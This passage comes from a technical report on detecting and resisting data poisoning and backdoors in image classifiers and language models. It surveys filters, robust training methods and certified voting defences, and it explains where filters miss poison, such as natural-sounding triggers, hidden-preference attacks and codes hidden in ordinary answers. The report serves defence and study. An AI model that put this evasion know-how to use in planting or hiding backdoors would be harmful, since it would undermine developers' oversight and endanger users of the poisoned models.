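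The researchers told SPECTRE the target class and the number of poisoned pictures, so its figures overstate how well it would do without that information. The other comparisons may overstate SCR's advantage, since its developers ran the rival filters. SCR found at least 98% of the poison in every test, including those using one of the two attacks by Qi and colleagues. After retraining, the attacks' average success rate was below 1% on all three datasets. SCR also removed nothing from the unpoisoned versions of the datasets.

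On CIFAR-10, SCR wrongly removed an average of 2% of the clean pictures, or about 1,000. If they all came from the target class, that class lost around a fifth of its clean data. SCR also assumes that the attacker has only one target label, because it finds the poisoned class by comparing it with the others. When SCR skipped that comparison and filtered every class, it removed between 47% and 63% of the clean pictures.

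The trusted pictures may be the hardest requirement to meet. The door system has 500 employees, so it would need 15,000 photographs that the developer knows are clean, which is 15% of the training set.

*Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026) uses the training loss instead of representations, on the assumption that models learn poisoned examples more easily than clean ones. The method keeps the half of the data with the lowest loss, where poison is more concentrated, and trains a model on it that has a stronger backdoor. That model helps to identify the poison in the full dataset. Some clean examples are just as easy to learn, so a cut-off on the loss alone would not separate poisoned examples from clean ones exactly.

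Good results on small benchmarks may not carry over to larger datasets. Abad and colleagues found that over 73% of the backdoor defences in their review had been tested on MNIST (handwritten digits) or CIFAR-10, but only about 20% on the full ImageNet. Researchers had almost never tested them against an attacker who knew about the defence. Abad and colleagues also ran more than 3,000 experiments and found that defences often became much less effective on harder datasets. The largest dataset in the SCR tests, Tiny ImageNet, is only about as big as the door system's training set.

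## Filters for large text collections

A language model's pretraining collection is far larger than any of these image sets. The image filters can examine one class at a time, where the poison makes up a much larger share of the data than it does in the full set. Web pages have no class labels, so the developer has to find the poison in the collection as a whole.

Poisoned text is extremely rare in large text collections. The 250 documents that Souly and colleagues planted made up 0.00016% of the text used to train their largest model. If the clean documents were about as long as the poisoned ones, the guarantee for Spectral Signatures would require a gap between the two groups of about 1,900 times the spread $\sigma$, compared with 24.5 times when 1% of a class is poisoned.

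Cost is another obstacle. A collection of 10 trillion tokens contains about six billion documents of the length Souly and colleagues used, and training a full-size model on it just to inspect the data would roughly double the cost of pretraining. Developers therefore mostly filter text with simple rules or with models trained earlier on other data. Those models have never learned the backdoor, so their representations don't reflect the trigger the way a poisoned model's do, and the filter can work only if something about the text itself is unusual.

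### How much a filter has to catch

As an illustration, suppose an attack needs more than 100 poisoned documents in the training data, as the gibberish backdoor of Souly and colleagues did. If $n$ poisoned documents reach the filter, it must remove at least a fraction $1 - 100/n$ of them to stop the attack.

| Planted documents | Share the filter must remove | Left by a filter that catches 90% |
|---|---|---|
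| 250 | 60% | 25 |
| 2,500 | 96% | 250 |
| 25,000 | 99.6% | 2,500 |

A filter that catches 90% of poisoned documents forces an attacker to make ten times as many attempts. At the inclusion rate that Graf and colleagues estimate for web comments, getting 250 documents into the final training set would take about 1.9 million attempts instead of 190,000. That might deter some attackers, but a well-funded one could probably still manage it.

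An average detection rate can also mislead. The documents in one attack tend to resemble one another, so a filter may catch nearly all of them or nearly none.

False alarms also matter, because a filter that wrongly flags 0.1% of a billion documents flags a million clean ones. If it also catches 2,400 of 2,500 poisoned documents, a reviewer checking the flagged documents by hand would read more than 400 clean ones for each poisoned one. Deleting every flagged document automatically is more practical, since developers already discard most web pages and losing another 0.1% would matter little. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the filter would delete 50 million clean documents, and many of them could be of one kind, such as computer code.

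### Duplicates, rules and quality scores

Deduplication removes pages that are copies or near-copies of others. It can catch an attacker who publishes the same document many times, but pages that share only a planted comment are still mostly different from each other. When Graf and colleagues added deduplication to their simulated pipeline, it did not change how many planted comments survived. Comparing sentences or paragraphs instead of whole pages might reveal the repetition, though it would also flag quotations, licences and other text that many sites share for good reasons.

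Rule-based filters check a page's form. The Olmo team's rules, which Graf and colleagues used, block some web addresses and remove pages that are the wrong length, contain too many symbols or repeat themselves. A small classifier then gives each remaining page a quality score, with a different cut-off for each topic.

Developers use these filters to remove junk, but the filters are poor at distinguishing poison from ordinary comments. They passed 5.5% of pages with planted comments and 7.2% of pages with their original comments. If equal numbers of both went in, 43% of the pages that passed would contain poison.

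The filters should do better against poison that looks like junk, such as the random tokens that Souly and colleagues used.

### Tests for improbable words

A trigger made of a rare word or string stands out because a language model doesn't expect it. Qi, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *ONION*, turned this into a filter. It deletes each word of a sentence in turn and measures how far the perplexity falls. The suspicion score of word $i$ is

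$$f_i = p_0 - p_i,$$

where $p_0$ is the perplexity of the whole sentence and $p_i$ is the perplexity without that word. Suppose a sentence has a perplexity of 200. If deleting a nonsense word lowers it to 60, that word scores 140. If deleting an ordinary word lowers it only to 190, that word scores 10. The filter removes every word whose score exceeds a threshold.

Qi, Chen and colleagues designed the method mainly for inputs to a finished model, but a developer can also apply it to training data. In a test on film reviews with a rare word as the trigger, it removed 76% of the trigger words. Only 56% of the words it removed from the poisoned reviews were triggers, and it deleted an average of 0.63 words from each clean review. Across all their tests of five attacks on three datasets, the method lowered the attack success rate by an average of 56 percentage points.

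These texts were short, and an odd word raises the perplexity of a long text much less. Suppose a model gives every token a probability of 1 in 20, which makes the perplexity 20. Replacing one token with a trigger that has a probability of one in a million raises the perplexity of a 20-token sentence to 34, but that of a 1,000-token document only to 20.2. Checking each token's own probability would avoid this dilution, but web text is full of names, typing errors and serial numbers that also have low probabilities. The original method also takes a lot of computation on long documents, because it needs a separate perplexity calculation for every word.

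The test also misses triggers that read naturally. *RAP* (2021) points out that a natural sentence used as a trigger hardly changes the perplexity, so ONION fails to remove it. In *GradSentry*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried ONION on language models with a backdoor triggered by writing style, and the attack still succeeded 93–99% of the time. ONION also cut the models' accuracy on clean questions by 8 to 25 percentage points across the attacks they tested. *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026) reports that, on a set of news articles, ONION reduced the success rate of one inserted-word attack to 26–50%, while two other attacks still worked at least 98% of the time.

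Poisoned text is sometimes more predictable than clean text, so filters that remove high-perplexity text can miss it. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) studies poison hidden in training data presented as a way to improve a model's benchmark scores. With the false-alarm rate limited to 5%, a perplexity filter caught 2.8% of the poison in one dataset and none of the poison with triggers based on meaning.

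The same study tried removing the examples with the highest loss after a short round of fine-tuning on the poisoned data. This did far worse than chance. A random poisoned example had a higher loss than a random clean one 2.9% of the time on one dataset and 0.0% on the other two, compared with 50% for a useless filter. Removing the examples with the lowest loss should therefore have removed most of this poison. But a developer doesn't know in advance whether the poison will be unusually hard or unusually easy to predict, and many clean examples are easy to predict too.

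### Language-model judges

A language model can assess a document's meaning, so it may detect a harmful instruction or strange reply that contains no improbable words. *Phantom Transfer* tested such judges and a filter that flags words much more common in the suspect data than in a reference set. Both methods caught every example of a standard backdoor attack with a conspicuous inserted trigger.

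The filters failed against the attack that the paper introduces. In this attack, a model with a hidden preference for a subject, such as the United Kingdom, writes short answers to unrelated requests, and the researchers remove every answer that refers to the subject. Other models trained on the remaining answers still pick up the preference. The next table gives the share of the data that each filter caught for both attacks. The ranges cover four subjects.

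| Filter | Conspicuous trigger | Hidden preference |
|---|---|---|
| Word frequencies, ordinary reference data | 100% | 4.1–5.1% |
| Word frequencies, clean version of the same data | Not tested | 4.3–5.4% |
| Judge with no information about the attack | 100% | 0.1–1.2% |
| Judge that knows the method and the subject | Not tested | 1.4–5.8% |

The uninformed judge also flagged 7.8% of a clean dataset, a larger share than in any of the poisoned ones. On the conspicuous attack, its false-alarm rate was 6.0%, partly because it flagged harmful replies unrelated to the trigger.

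The filters did little to weaken the hidden-preference attack. After 10% of the examples were deleted at random, GPT-4.1 named the attacker's subject as its favourite in 33–80% of answers. After the informed judge filtered the data, the range was 22–66%. Having another model paraphrase every answer helped somewhat more, lowering the range to 8–60%. Activation Clustering, Spectral Signatures and SPECTRE did not stop the attack either. The researchers ran these three on representations from a separate, clean model, which put them at a disadvantage compared with using a model trained on the poisoned data.

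These detection rates partly result from the experiment's design. While preparing the poison, the researchers discarded anything that the same judge model rated as favourable to the subject, so few such examples were left for it to detect.

The attack also requires much more poisoned data than most contributors could supply. The main tests used only poisoned data, and the effect depended on the poisoned share rather than the number of examples. Another version had a trigger, so that mentioning one subject brought out a preference for another. It used 25,000 poisoned examples in a set of 50,000, and also survived both the informed judge and paraphrasing. The result is therefore most relevant to developers who get all or a large part of a fine-tuning set from one supplier.

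A judge can filter accurately when it is told exactly what to look for. In the same study, the researchers reconstructed two attacks that hide a code in ordinary-looking answers and gave a GPT-5 judge the codebook, which a real developer would not have. For each attack, the judge removed all 1,035 encoded examples and none of the 1,035 clean ones.

*Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, October 2026) showed that harmful training data could pass a safety screen and still make a small model misaligned, although its test did not involve triggers.

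Judging a whole pretraining collection would take a lot of computation but would be possible. By a common rule of thumb, a model uses about a third as much computation to read a token as to train on it, so a judge one-tenth the size of the new model would add about 3% to the computation needed for pretraining. Running a small classifier on everything and sending only the suspicious documents to a large judge would take less, but any poison the classifier missed would never reach the judge.

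### Filters that examine gradients

The best recent results for text come from fine-tuning, where datasets are small enough for the developer to examine how each example would change the model. Zhao and colleagues start with a model that hasn't yet trained on the suspect data. For each example, they compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the final layer's parameters, which gives the direction in which training would move those parameters.

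The gradient is a large table of numbers, which a standard calculation breaks down into separate patterns. The strength of each pattern is its singular value. The filter takes the 16 largest singular values, $\sigma_1, \dots, \sigma_{16}$, and computes

$$p_j = \frac{\sigma_j}{\sum_l \sigma_l}, \qquad \bar H = -\frac{1}{\log 16}\sum_{j=1}^{16} p_j \log p_j.$$

The score $\bar H$ is 0 if a single pattern accounts for the whole change and 1 if all 16 are equally strong. Zhao and colleagues argue that a clean example mostly reinforces what the model already does. A poisoned example has to teach both the normal task and the response to the trigger, so its gradient is spread over more patterns and its score is higher.

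The filter found all of the poison in all 16 tests, which combined four question-and-answer datasets with four attacks that each poisoned 10% of the data. Attack success rates, which had ranged from 50% to 99.5%, fell to zero. The published scores imply a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% or less on two of the datasets, 0.6% on another and 8–10% on the last. On that last dataset, an older filter that clusters gradients removed no clean examples but missed about 11% of the poison.

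The filter also found all of the poison when as little as 1% of the data was poisoned, though with more false alarms. A 1% share is still thousands of times larger than the share that the 250 poisoned documents make up in a pretraining collection. The filter normally sets its cut-off in the dip between two peaks in the scores, one for clean examples and one for poisoned ones. If poison is extremely rare, the second peak won't be visible, and the filter uses a fixed cut-off instead.

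All four attacks also taught the model to include in its answer a fixed sentence with a malicious link. A response that fits the question better might produce a less distinctive gradient. Zhao and colleagues say that using the method for pretraining needs further study.

Computing power may be the smaller difficulty. The filter takes 20–50 milliseconds per example with a 7-billion-parameter model. At that speed, a billion examples would take 230 to 580 days on the same hardware, or less than a day on a thousand such machines. Web documents are much longer than these questions and answers, so filtering them would take longer.

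*TraceGuard* (2026) reports similarly strong results for multimodal data (text combined with other media, such as pictures). Over 19 poisoned datasets, its filter found an average of 98.4% of the poison, never less than 90%, and wrongly flagged an average of 5.4% of the clean data. The best of three rival filters found 46.9% of the poison and wrongly removed 23% of the clean data. A filter for plain text can't compare a caption with its picture, so these rates may not hold for text alone. Even if they did, 400 of 25,000 planted documents would survive, four times the number allowed in the earlier illustration, and the filter would discard 54 million of every billion clean documents.

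### Poison in ordinary prose

All of these filters depend on some difference between poisoned and clean text, but poison written as ordinary prose may have no repeated passages, improbable words or openly harmful content. In the agent experiments by Hu and colleagues, the most effective poison presented the link between the trigger and the command as a routine technical fact. Many legitimate web pages include instructions to download and run an installation script, so a judge would need evidence that the poisoned page's instruction is false or that the address belongs to an attacker, and the page may contain no such evidence.

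The problem with the cats in hats occurs in text too. Hu and colleagues argue that filters would also need to catch nearly all of the poison, because a small amount can be enough to plant a backdoor.

An attacker's poison may be easier to detect across the whole collection than one page at a time. The attacker needs the model to learn one particular command, so the same web address has to appear in many documents. A developer could list the addresses that appear in download commands on many unrelated sites and check who owns them. Popular software would cause many false alarms, but the developer would be checking a list of addresses instead of billions of pages. This would not help against a backdoor that has no fixed output, such as one that makes a model write subtly insecure code.

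### Tracing a failure back to its source

If a filter misses the poison and somebody later sees the model misbehave, the developer can use that behaviour as a clue to find the poisoned documents. An ordinary text search may be enough to find every document that contains the trigger if it is a rare string, but if the trigger is a company's name, the search also returns every harmless page about the company.

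Training-data attribution instead estimates how much each training example contributed to a particular output. A simple version uses gradients. Let $z'$ be the input together with the bad answer, and let $z$ be a training document. A small training step on $z$ changes the parameters by $-\eta\nabla\ell(z)$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The loss on the bad answer then changes by approximately

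$$-\eta\, \nabla\ell(z') \cdot \nabla\ell(z).$$

Training on a document $z$ made the bad answer more likely if it lowered the loss on that answer. Suppose a model has two parameters, the gradient of the loss on the bad answer is $(0, 2)$, and the learning rate is $\eta = 0.01$. A poisoned document with gradient $(0.1, 1.5)$ lowers the loss on the bad answer by 0.03, while a clean one with gradient $(3, 0.1)$ lowers it by only 0.002. The developer would therefore read the poisoned document first.

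The estimate covers one small step from one set of parameters, but a real model changes a great deal between training on a document and the end of training. A high score also shows only that a document was influential. A legitimate page of installation instructions might make the attacker's command more likely because the model learns from it what such commands look like. Above all, the developer needs an example of the failure, which usually means the trigger has already been used. The image filter built by Khaddaj and colleagues needs no such example, but it relies on training 100,000 models.

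Signals inside the model may reveal bad data before its behaviour does. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes models fine-tuned on 6,000 examples, some of them deliberately incorrect. The models gave broadly misaligned answers only when somewhere between 25% and 75% of the data was bad, but an internal feature associated with misalignment became active at 5%. A developer could use such a feature to decide which datasets to inspect more closely. The experiment did not involve triggers, however, and tests that lack the trigger would miss a feature that becomes active only when the trigger is present.

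## Training methods that resist poisoned data

A filter can miss poison that looks like ordinary data. Robust training leaves the poison in the training set and changes how the model learns from that data. About a third of the defences that Abad and colleagues reviewed work this way. The developer has to control the training run, but for the main methods doesn't need to know the trigger or the target label.

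### Unlearning what the model learns first

Models often learn a backdoor faster than their main task, because a single feature predicts the label of every poisoned picture. In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) trained networks on CIFAR-10 under nine attacks, each poisoning 10% of the pictures. For six of the attacks, the average loss on poisoned pictures fell almost to zero within two passes through the data. The loss on clean pictures fell much more slowly.

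Simply deleting the pictures with the lowest loss after a few passes doesn't work. Some poisoned pictures still have a high loss at that point, and strong attacks can succeed with only 50 or 100 of them. If training goes on for much longer, many clean pictures have a low loss as well. Li and colleagues therefore widen the gap before using it:

1. For 20 passes, the network learns normally from pictures with a loss above 0.5, which corresponds to giving the correct label a probability of 61%. When a picture's loss drops below 0.5, training pushes it back up.
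2. The developer isolates the 1% of pictures with the lowest loss.
3. The network trains normally on all the pictures for 60 passes to regain accuracy.
4. For the last 20 passes, it keeps learning from the other 99% while unlearning the isolated 1%, so each step raises the loss on those pictures.

The threshold in the first step keeps the loss on clean pictures from falling much below it, but the loss on many poisoned ones does so because the network learns them so quickly. In a test with the BadNets attack, poisoned pictures made up 100% of those isolated with the threshold and only 26% of those isolated without it.

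Those isolated pictures were only 500 of the 5,000 poisoned ones. Deleting them and retraining from scratch left the backdoor working 100% of the time, but unlearning them reduced its success rate to 3%. All the poisoned pictures share a trigger and a target label, so weakening the association between them on a few pictures weakens it on the rest.

Across ten attacks on CIFAR-10, the method lowered the average success rate from 98% to 8%. It lowered the average to 7% on traffic signs and 6% on a 12-class subset of ImageNet. It did worst against attacks whose triggers vary or blend into the whole picture. One attack, which combined features of ordinary pictures, still succeeded 30% of the time. When 70% of the data was poisoned, two of the four attacks tested succeeded more than 60% of the time.

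For a pooled dataset, very small amounts of poison are a more realistic problem. Li and colleagues tested no poisoning rate below 1%, or 500 pictures. The door system has 60 poisoned photographs among about 100,000, so isolating 1% would mean unlearning at least 940 clean ones. That might do little harm, since the method reduced accuracy on an unpoisoned dataset only from 89.1% to 88.4%. But networks learn a backdoor more slowly when there is less poison, so the method might not isolate the 60 poisoned photographs. An attacker could also design poison whose loss stays high. Li and colleagues did not test this, and said it was unclear how to do it without controlling the training.

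Other researchers have had mixed results with the method. Pu and colleagues retested it with 5% of the data poisoned and a slightly higher loss threshold. On CIFAR-10, a clean-label attack that adds a faint wave pattern succeeded 48% of the time, compared with 0.1% in the original study. An attack that slightly warps the picture succeeded 89% of the time, more often than it did without a defence. The average success rate over five attacks was 29% on CIFAR-10 and 56% on Tiny ImageNet. Pu and colleagues were promoting a rival defence, but their results suggest that the method depends heavily on its settings.

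A newer approach gives the network a spare "decoy" branch to learn the backdoor. In *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026), the main branch's attack success rate on CIFAR-10 fell to 0% during training, while the decoy's stayed at 100%. The method has to separate both the features and the predictions of the two branches, and it failed in most cases when either separation was left out.

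### Learning features without labels

A network learns to connect the trigger with the target label because it learns its features and its labels together. Huang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process*, separate the two:

1. The developer removes all the labels and trains the network to give similar representations to altered copies of the same picture. The alterations include cropping, blurring and changing the colours, which also tend to damage the trigger.
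2. The developer freezes these features and trains only the last layers on the labels. The half of the pictures with the lowest loss keep their labels.
3. The whole network trains on both halves, using the doubtful pictures without their labels.

A low loss here suggests that a picture is clean, whereas in Anti-Backdoor Learning it suggests poison. The frozen features depend on what a picture shows, so a photograph of a colleague wearing the attacker's glasses should end up near that colleague's other photographs. This makes the last layers harder to train to label it with the senior employee's name, so its loss should stay higher.

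With 5% of the data poisoned by mislabelled pictures, the attacks succeeded less than 2% of the time on CIFAR-10, and less than 0.5% of the time on a 30-class subset of ImageNet and a set of 9,051 photographs of 30 people. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by 2 to 3 percentage points. Most of the protection comes from the first step, learning the features without labels, because when the researchers changed only that step and used labels, the attacks succeeded at least 98% of the time.

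The argument is weaker for clean-label poison, because the pictures belong to the target class. The defence still reduced the success rate of Turner and colleagues' attack to below 0.5%. Huang and colleagues suggest that it worked because the attack makes its pictures look like other classes to a network. This explanation would not cover a clean-label attack that leaves the ordinary content of its pictures unchanged.

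The developer must also choose what share of the labels to keep. If the share is too large, enough poisoned pictures can keep their labels for the backdoor to form in the last step. At 50%, 6 to 38 of the 25,000 pictures that kept their labels were poisoned, too few to plant any of the backdoors tested.

Huang and colleagues tested an attacker who knew about the defence and had the whole clean dataset. The attacker designed a trigger that covered the entire picture and was meant to make the poisoned pictures cluster together even without labels. The attack succeeded 99.7% of the time on an ordinary network and 1.0% of the time on a defended one. They suggest that the trigger suited the attacker's own copy of the network but not one trained afresh.

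They set aside attacks on label-free learning itself because, they say, these require control of the training as well as the data. However, Carlini and Terzis planted backdoors in models trained on pictures and captions by poisoning only the data. Captions are a kind of label, so this is not a direct counterexample, but it makes the label-free first step look less safe than the experiments suggest.

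### Limiting the influence of each example

Differential privacy limits how much any single training example can affect a model. It was originally meant to stop models from revealing personal data, but the same limit applies to poisoned examples.

The usual method changes how training combines the gradients $g_i$ of the examples in a batch. It shortens any gradient longer than a limit $C$, which is called clipping, and then adds random noise:

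$$\tilde g = \frac{1}{B}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{B} \frac{g_i}{\max(1,\ \|g_i\|/C)} + \text{noise}\right),$$

where $B$ is the number of examples in the batch. The noise has standard deviation $\sigma C$, so a larger $\sigma$ means more noise.

Goldblum and colleagues explain that poisoned examples tend to produce gradients that are larger than those of clean examples and point in different directions. Clipping the gradients reduces the difference in size, and adding noise obscures the difference in direction. In the earlier comparison, the correction was 0.99 for the mislabelled photograph and 0.01 for the one already recognised. Clipping at 0.1 lowers the first to 0.1 and leaves the second unchanged, so the ratio falls from 99 to 10.

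A training procedure $M$ is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if, for any two training sets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one example, and any set $S$ of possible models,

$$\Pr(M(D') \in S) \le e^{\varepsilon}\, \Pr(M(D) \in S).$$

Under $\varepsilon$-differential privacy, changing one training example can increase the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, so changing $k$ examples can increase it by at most $e^{k\varepsilon}$. Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019) use this bound in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* to limit what a poisoner can achieve. The limit applies even if the attacker knows the whole training set and the training procedure, as long as they don't know the random noise.

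Suppose $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and clean training has a 1% chance of producing a model that happens to respond to the trigger. Ten poisoned examples can multiply that chance by at most $e^{1} \approx 2.7$, raising it to at most 2.7%. With 47 examples, the bound exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing. With 250, the factor is $e^{25}$, or about 72 billion. To give 250 examples the same bound as 10, the developer would need $\varepsilon = 0.004$, which requires much more noise or much more clean data.

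The method above usually gives a slightly weaker guarantee, which adds a small constant $\delta$ to the right-hand side of the inequality. This extra term also grows with the number of poisoned examples.

An attack may still fail when the bound guarantees nothing. When Ma and colleagues attacked two types of private learner, the attacks did less damage than the theory allowed. Huang and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10 better show how the method handles backdoors. The table shows the attack success rates for three amounts of poison. Without a defence, clean accuracy was about 95%.

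| Noise $\sigma$ | Clean accuracy | 2,500 mislabelled pictures | 1,250 clean-label pictures | 300 clean-label pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clipping only) | 89–90% | 100% | 98.0% | 88.8% |
| 0.05 | 81–82% | 100% | 99.4% | 4.3% |
| 0.1 | 70% | 100% | 80.3% | 6.7% |
| 0.3 | 52–53% | 100% | 69.0% | 8.8% |
| 0.5 | 44% | 14.6% | 8.0% | 3.5% |

The defence worked against thousands of mislabelled pictures only once the model was too inaccurate to use. It worked against 300 clean-label pictures at the lowest noise level shown, though accuracy still fell by about 13 percentage points. This fits the theory, which predicts the most protection when there is little poison. No test used fewer than 300 poisoned pictures, so it is unclear how much accuracy the model would lose in stopping a smaller attack.

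*Does Differential Privacy Prevent Backdoor Attacks in Practice?* (2023) reports Jagielski and Oprea's argument that the protection from differentially private training may come from other training settings, not the noise. In Huang and colleagues' tests, clipping without noise gave almost no protection, so the noise seems to have mattered there. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) has since obtained stronger guarantees than earlier analyses for the same kind of training, in tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The guarantees still weaken with more passes through the training data.

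### Choosing settings that make backdoors harder to learn

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov doubt that most engineers will adopt defences that require rebuilding their training process. They estimate that decoupled training takes 3 to 12 times as long as ordinary training. Their method, Mithridates, changes only settings that developers already adjust, such as the learning rate, the batch size and the amount of random error added to the labels.

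The researchers first measure how much poison an existing training recipe can withstand. As the poisoned share of the data rises, the attack success rate stays low, climbs steeply and then levels off. The resistance point is the share at which the steep climb starts to slow. In practice, they use the share at which the success rate is halfway between its lowest and highest values.

The developer doesn't know what backdoor an attacker will choose, so Mithridates plants an easy one as a test. Its trigger is the random pattern that covers 5% of each input and needed only three poisoned pictures on CIFAR-10. Because this pattern is easy to learn, most realistic backdoors should need more poisoned data. On the same dataset, the resistance point was nine pictures for a strong clean-label attack, 27 for a backdoor with two target labels, 97 for a single-pixel trigger and 128 for a pattern that moved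 and changed size.

The test is conservative because it probably underestimates how much poison a real attacker would need. The researchers compared it with only four other backdoors, so it is not a proof. A larger trigger could need even less poison, but they dismiss that case because an attacker could use an adversarial patch instead.

The developer then poisons a copy of the data with twice as many test examples as the resistance point and searches for settings that keep accuracy high and prevent the backdoor from forming. The table gives the published resistance points as numbers of examples.

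| Dataset | Resistance point before | After | Increase | Accuracy lost (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 21 | 72 | 3.4 times | 2.2 |
| CelebA (smiling or not) | 50 | 197 | 3.9 times | 1.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3 | 16 | 5.3 times | 2.8 |
| ImageNet | 51 | 128 | 2.5 times | 3.3 |
| RTE (text) | 10 | 39 | 3.9 times | 1.3 |

The new settings also raised the number of examples needed for the four other backdoors by 2.7 to 3.7 times. But on CIFAR-10, a ninefold increase lowered accuracy by 15 percentage points, and a hundredfold increase lowered it by 42.

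Settings that stop a model from learning a few poisoned examples also make it harder for the model to learn a few unusual clean ones. When the researchers removed 90% of the cats from CIFAR-10, these settings made the model worse at recognising the remaining cats. The door system might similarly get worse at recognising employees with few photographs.

An attacker who can't see the recipe doesn't know whether the developer has done any of this. If 60 poisoned photographs are just enough to plant the backdoor under an ordinary recipe, the attacker might need 180 to 300 under a more resistant one. One person could still supply that many, but the average employee has only 200 clean photographs. The poisoned photographs could outnumber the clean ones under the senior employee's name, and a reviewer who checked that name would have a much better chance of noticing them.

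### How far to trust the tests

A developer tuning any of these defences needs to know whether it is working, but can't measure the attack success rate without the trigger. Huang and colleagues gave differential privacy, a rival to their own method, its best chance by choosing the noise level from results on the actual attack, which a real developer could not do. A developer can instead plant a harmless test backdoor, as Mithridates does, and Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov suggest using it to tune other defences too.

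Abad and colleagues ran 15 defences with their default settings instead of tuning them. They acknowledge that this probably underestimates some defences, but it may be close to what a developer would do. On the full ImageNet, Anti-Backdoor Learning made the models nearly useless on clean pictures. On CIFAR-100, its average clean accuracy fell from 80% without poison to 64% with 1% poison and 18% with 20%. They did not test decoupled training.

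Only one defence, a filter called Metasift, combined high accuracy with a low attack success rate on ImageNet, but its average accuracy on CIFAR-100 was below 13%. A defence's success on one dataset, even a large one, evidently does not reliably predict its success on another.

The attacks chosen for tests also tend to make defences look better than they are. The most common in the papers Abad and colleagues reviewed are BadNets and the blended triggers of Chen and colleagues, both from 2017. Most tests use visible triggers and wrong labels. By Abad and colleagues' count, attackers who know about the defence are considered for 58% of the defences, which is more than the review's introduction suggests, but the count doesn't show how strong those attackers were.

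Their own experiments used poisoning rates of at least 0.5%, or about 6,400 pictures on ImageNet, so they provide little evidence about an attacker who contributes only a few dozen. The original tests of Anti-Backdoor Learning and decoupled training have the same gap.

Many defences assume the developer has clean data, examples of poison or extra trained models. Anti-Backdoor Learning and decoupled training need none of these, which makes them more practical for a pooled dataset. The developer still has to choose how many examples to isolate or trust without knowing how many are poisoned.

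Chance can also affect the results. When Abad and colleagues repeated one attack ten times, its success rate varied widely against more than half of the defences. Only about 5% of the papers reported how long the defence took to run.

### Applying these methods to language models

Li and colleagues and Huang and colleagues tested their methods only on images. The Mithridates experiments included one text model, BERT, which the researchers fine-tuned on 2,490 examples. BERT has 109 million parameters, far fewer than today's large language models. Bouger and colleagues tested their training method, which plants and removes harmless backdoors, on larger models.

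Anti-Backdoor Learning would be hard to use in pretraining, because it tracks each example's loss over 20 passes and a language model may see most of its text only once. It might suit fine-tuning better. In the fine-tuning tests in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, the poison nearly always had a lower loss than the clean examples, the pattern the method relies on.

Some backdoors would not show this pattern. Souly and colleagues' poison contains random tokens, which no model can learn to predict. If the tokens are drawn uniformly from a vocabulary of 100,000, the average loss on them cannot fall below about 11.5, compared with 3 for text with a perplexity of 20. The poisoned documents would therefore look hard to learn even after the backdoor had formed.

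Decoupled training has no obvious equivalent in pretraining, where the next token is the label and removing it would leave nothing to learn. In fine-tuning, a developer could treat the example answers as the labels, but the model would still get its features from pretraining data, which an attacker may also have poisoned.

Differential privacy works with any kind of data, but it slows training because each example's gradient must be clipped separately. Its guarantee would also have to cover an attacker who contributes at least 250 documents, and at that number even $\varepsilon = 0.1$ gives no meaningful guarantee.

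Mithridates may be the easiest of these methods to adapt to fine-tuning. The learning rate strongly affected how many poisoned examples Souly and colleagues needed for GPT-3.5, so training settings matter for language models too. But Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov trained about 500 models for each dataset, which would be far too many for pretraining. A developer could instead use small models to search for settings that resist backdoors, though those settings might not work in a large model.

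## Limiting what any one contributor can do

Filters and most robust training methods work only if poisoned data differ from clean data in a way the developer has anticipated. A developer can instead limit how much any example, or any contributor, can change the model's answers, without trying to find the poison. Differential privacy does this by adding noise. A developer can also train many models on separate data and combine their predictions by vote. The vote can come with a certificate, a proof that a prediction cannot change unless the attacker poisons more than a stated amount of data.

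### A vote among separately trained models

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) splits the training set into $k$ non-overlapping parts and trains a separate model on each. The models vote on each input, and the label with the most votes wins. A poisoned example is in only one part, so it can change at most one vote, even if it corrupts the model trained on that part.

Suppose 50 models classify a photograph of an employee at the office door. The employee's real name gets 35 votes, the senior employee's name gets 10, and the other five votes go to other names. At worst, one poisoned example moves a vote from the first name to the second, which narrows the gap by two. After 12 such changes the count is 23 to 22 and the answer is still correct, but a thirteenth would put the senior employee's name ahead by 23 to 22.

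In general, if the top two labels have $n_1$ and $n_2$ votes, the answer cannot change unless the attacker adds more than

$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{n_1 - n_2 - e}{2} \right\rfloor$$

poisoned examples, where $e$ is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 otherwise. Here $r$ is 12 either way.

The rule that assigns an example to a part must depend only on the example itself. Levine and Feizi add up a picture's pixel values, divide by $k$ and use the remainder to choose the part. If the developer instead assigned pictures to parts in turn, one extra picture near the start would shift all the later ones into different parts and could change every model. Training must also be repeatable, with a fixed order and fixed random seeds, so that the same part always produces the same model. Adding an example counts as one change, but altering an existing one counts as two because the altered version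 may belong in a different part.

The proof assumes that every poisoned example goes where it does the most damage. It therefore holds even if the attacker knows the assignment rule, all the clean data and the training procedure.

### Why the certificate covers triggers

A certificate applies to one input, which may contain a trigger. Suppose a photograph shows a colleague wearing the attacker's glasses, and models trained on clean data would vote 35 to 10 for the colleague's real name. Twelve poisoned photographs then cannot make the system give the senior employee's name, whatever the trigger looks like. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Wang and Feizi, 2023) points out that the trigger must not already fool models trained on clean data. If it does, the attacker does not need to poison the data.

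Glasses in a photograph may narrow the gap between the top two names by hiding part of the face. Certificates measured on ordinary test pictures may therefore overstate the protection for pictures that contain the trigger.

The developer can also calculate a certificate from models that may already be poisoned. If the system gives the senior employee's name by 35 votes to 10, it would have given the same answer even if any 12 of its training photographs had been removed. Twelve or fewer poisoned photographs therefore cannot have caused that answer, although 13 could have.

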